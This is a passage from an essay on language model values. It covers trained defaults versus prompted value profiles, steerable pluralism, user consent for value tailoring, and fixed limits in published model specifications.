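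If training has given a model a character, a prompt may only partly override it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use this idea to explain why prompts and training work better together. Han and colleagues' results make the distinction between the trained character and the prompted profile less clear, because the prompted profile shares much of its internal representation with the unprompted one and adds a component that may reflect compliance.

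The two accounts differ most clearly on what should happen when the instructions end. If training has established a center, models given different profiles should drift back toward the same default, whereas if context selects among equally available perspectives, they should have no particular tendency to return to one of them. The drift toward neutral that Kim and colleagues found in long conversations is compatible with a center, but it would also occur if an early instruction lost influence over time. Repeating the test with several values, and with conversations that bring out different perspectives, would help separate the explanations.

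### What should users be able to change?

Under either account, a developer can still ask how far users should be able to move the profile. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to accommodate different values. The model can present a range of reasonable answers, take on a requested perspective, or give answers distributed like those of a population. A model that follows one user's value profile is closest to the second, called steerable pluralism.

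Poole and Jahanbakhsh apply this idea to individuals because members of a demographic group may have very different priorities. Because a value profile is sensitive personal information, they propose that such a service get users' informed consent and let them withdraw it. They also want services to disclose when they have tailored content to someone's values, because advice that fits a person's priorities may be more persuasive.

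OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that separate adjustable defaults from fixed limits. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* include some rules that developers and users can change and others that neither can override. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets users adjust some behavior within bounds set by Anthropic and the business deploying the model, and it lists a few absolute prohibitions. Neither document expresses its limits as a Schwartz profile.

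A model with fixed limits can still serve users whose priorities differ from its default. It can advise an ambitious person to accept a demanding promotion and refuse to help them harm a rival, without putting benevolence first in every answer. In practice the two kinds of request may be harder to separate, because personas built on power and tradition were among those that most reliably led to harmful answers in Shen and colleagues' search.

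### A shared default is not a human standard

Similar defaults across models are weak evidence that the underlying values are universal among people. Developers train on overlapping text and often use similar methods to make models helpful and safe, so their models are not independent sources of evidence. Ye and colleagues also cite research on how similar the behavior of different models has become.

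The default resembles the human average in some respects, such as the low priority Europeans give to power. But concern for nature ranked much higher in GPT-4's answers across value anchors than it did among people. Averages also hide people who put power or achievement first, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's base model reflected these users' priorities least.

Universal agreement among people would not make a value profile morally binding. Schwartz's theory describes what people prioritize without ranking the values as better or worse. Someone who wants models to put benevolence first needs a moral argument, such as the harm it might prevent. Someone who wants a model to follow each user's own priorities also needs one, because a questionnaire can show what a person values but not whether a model should help them act on it.
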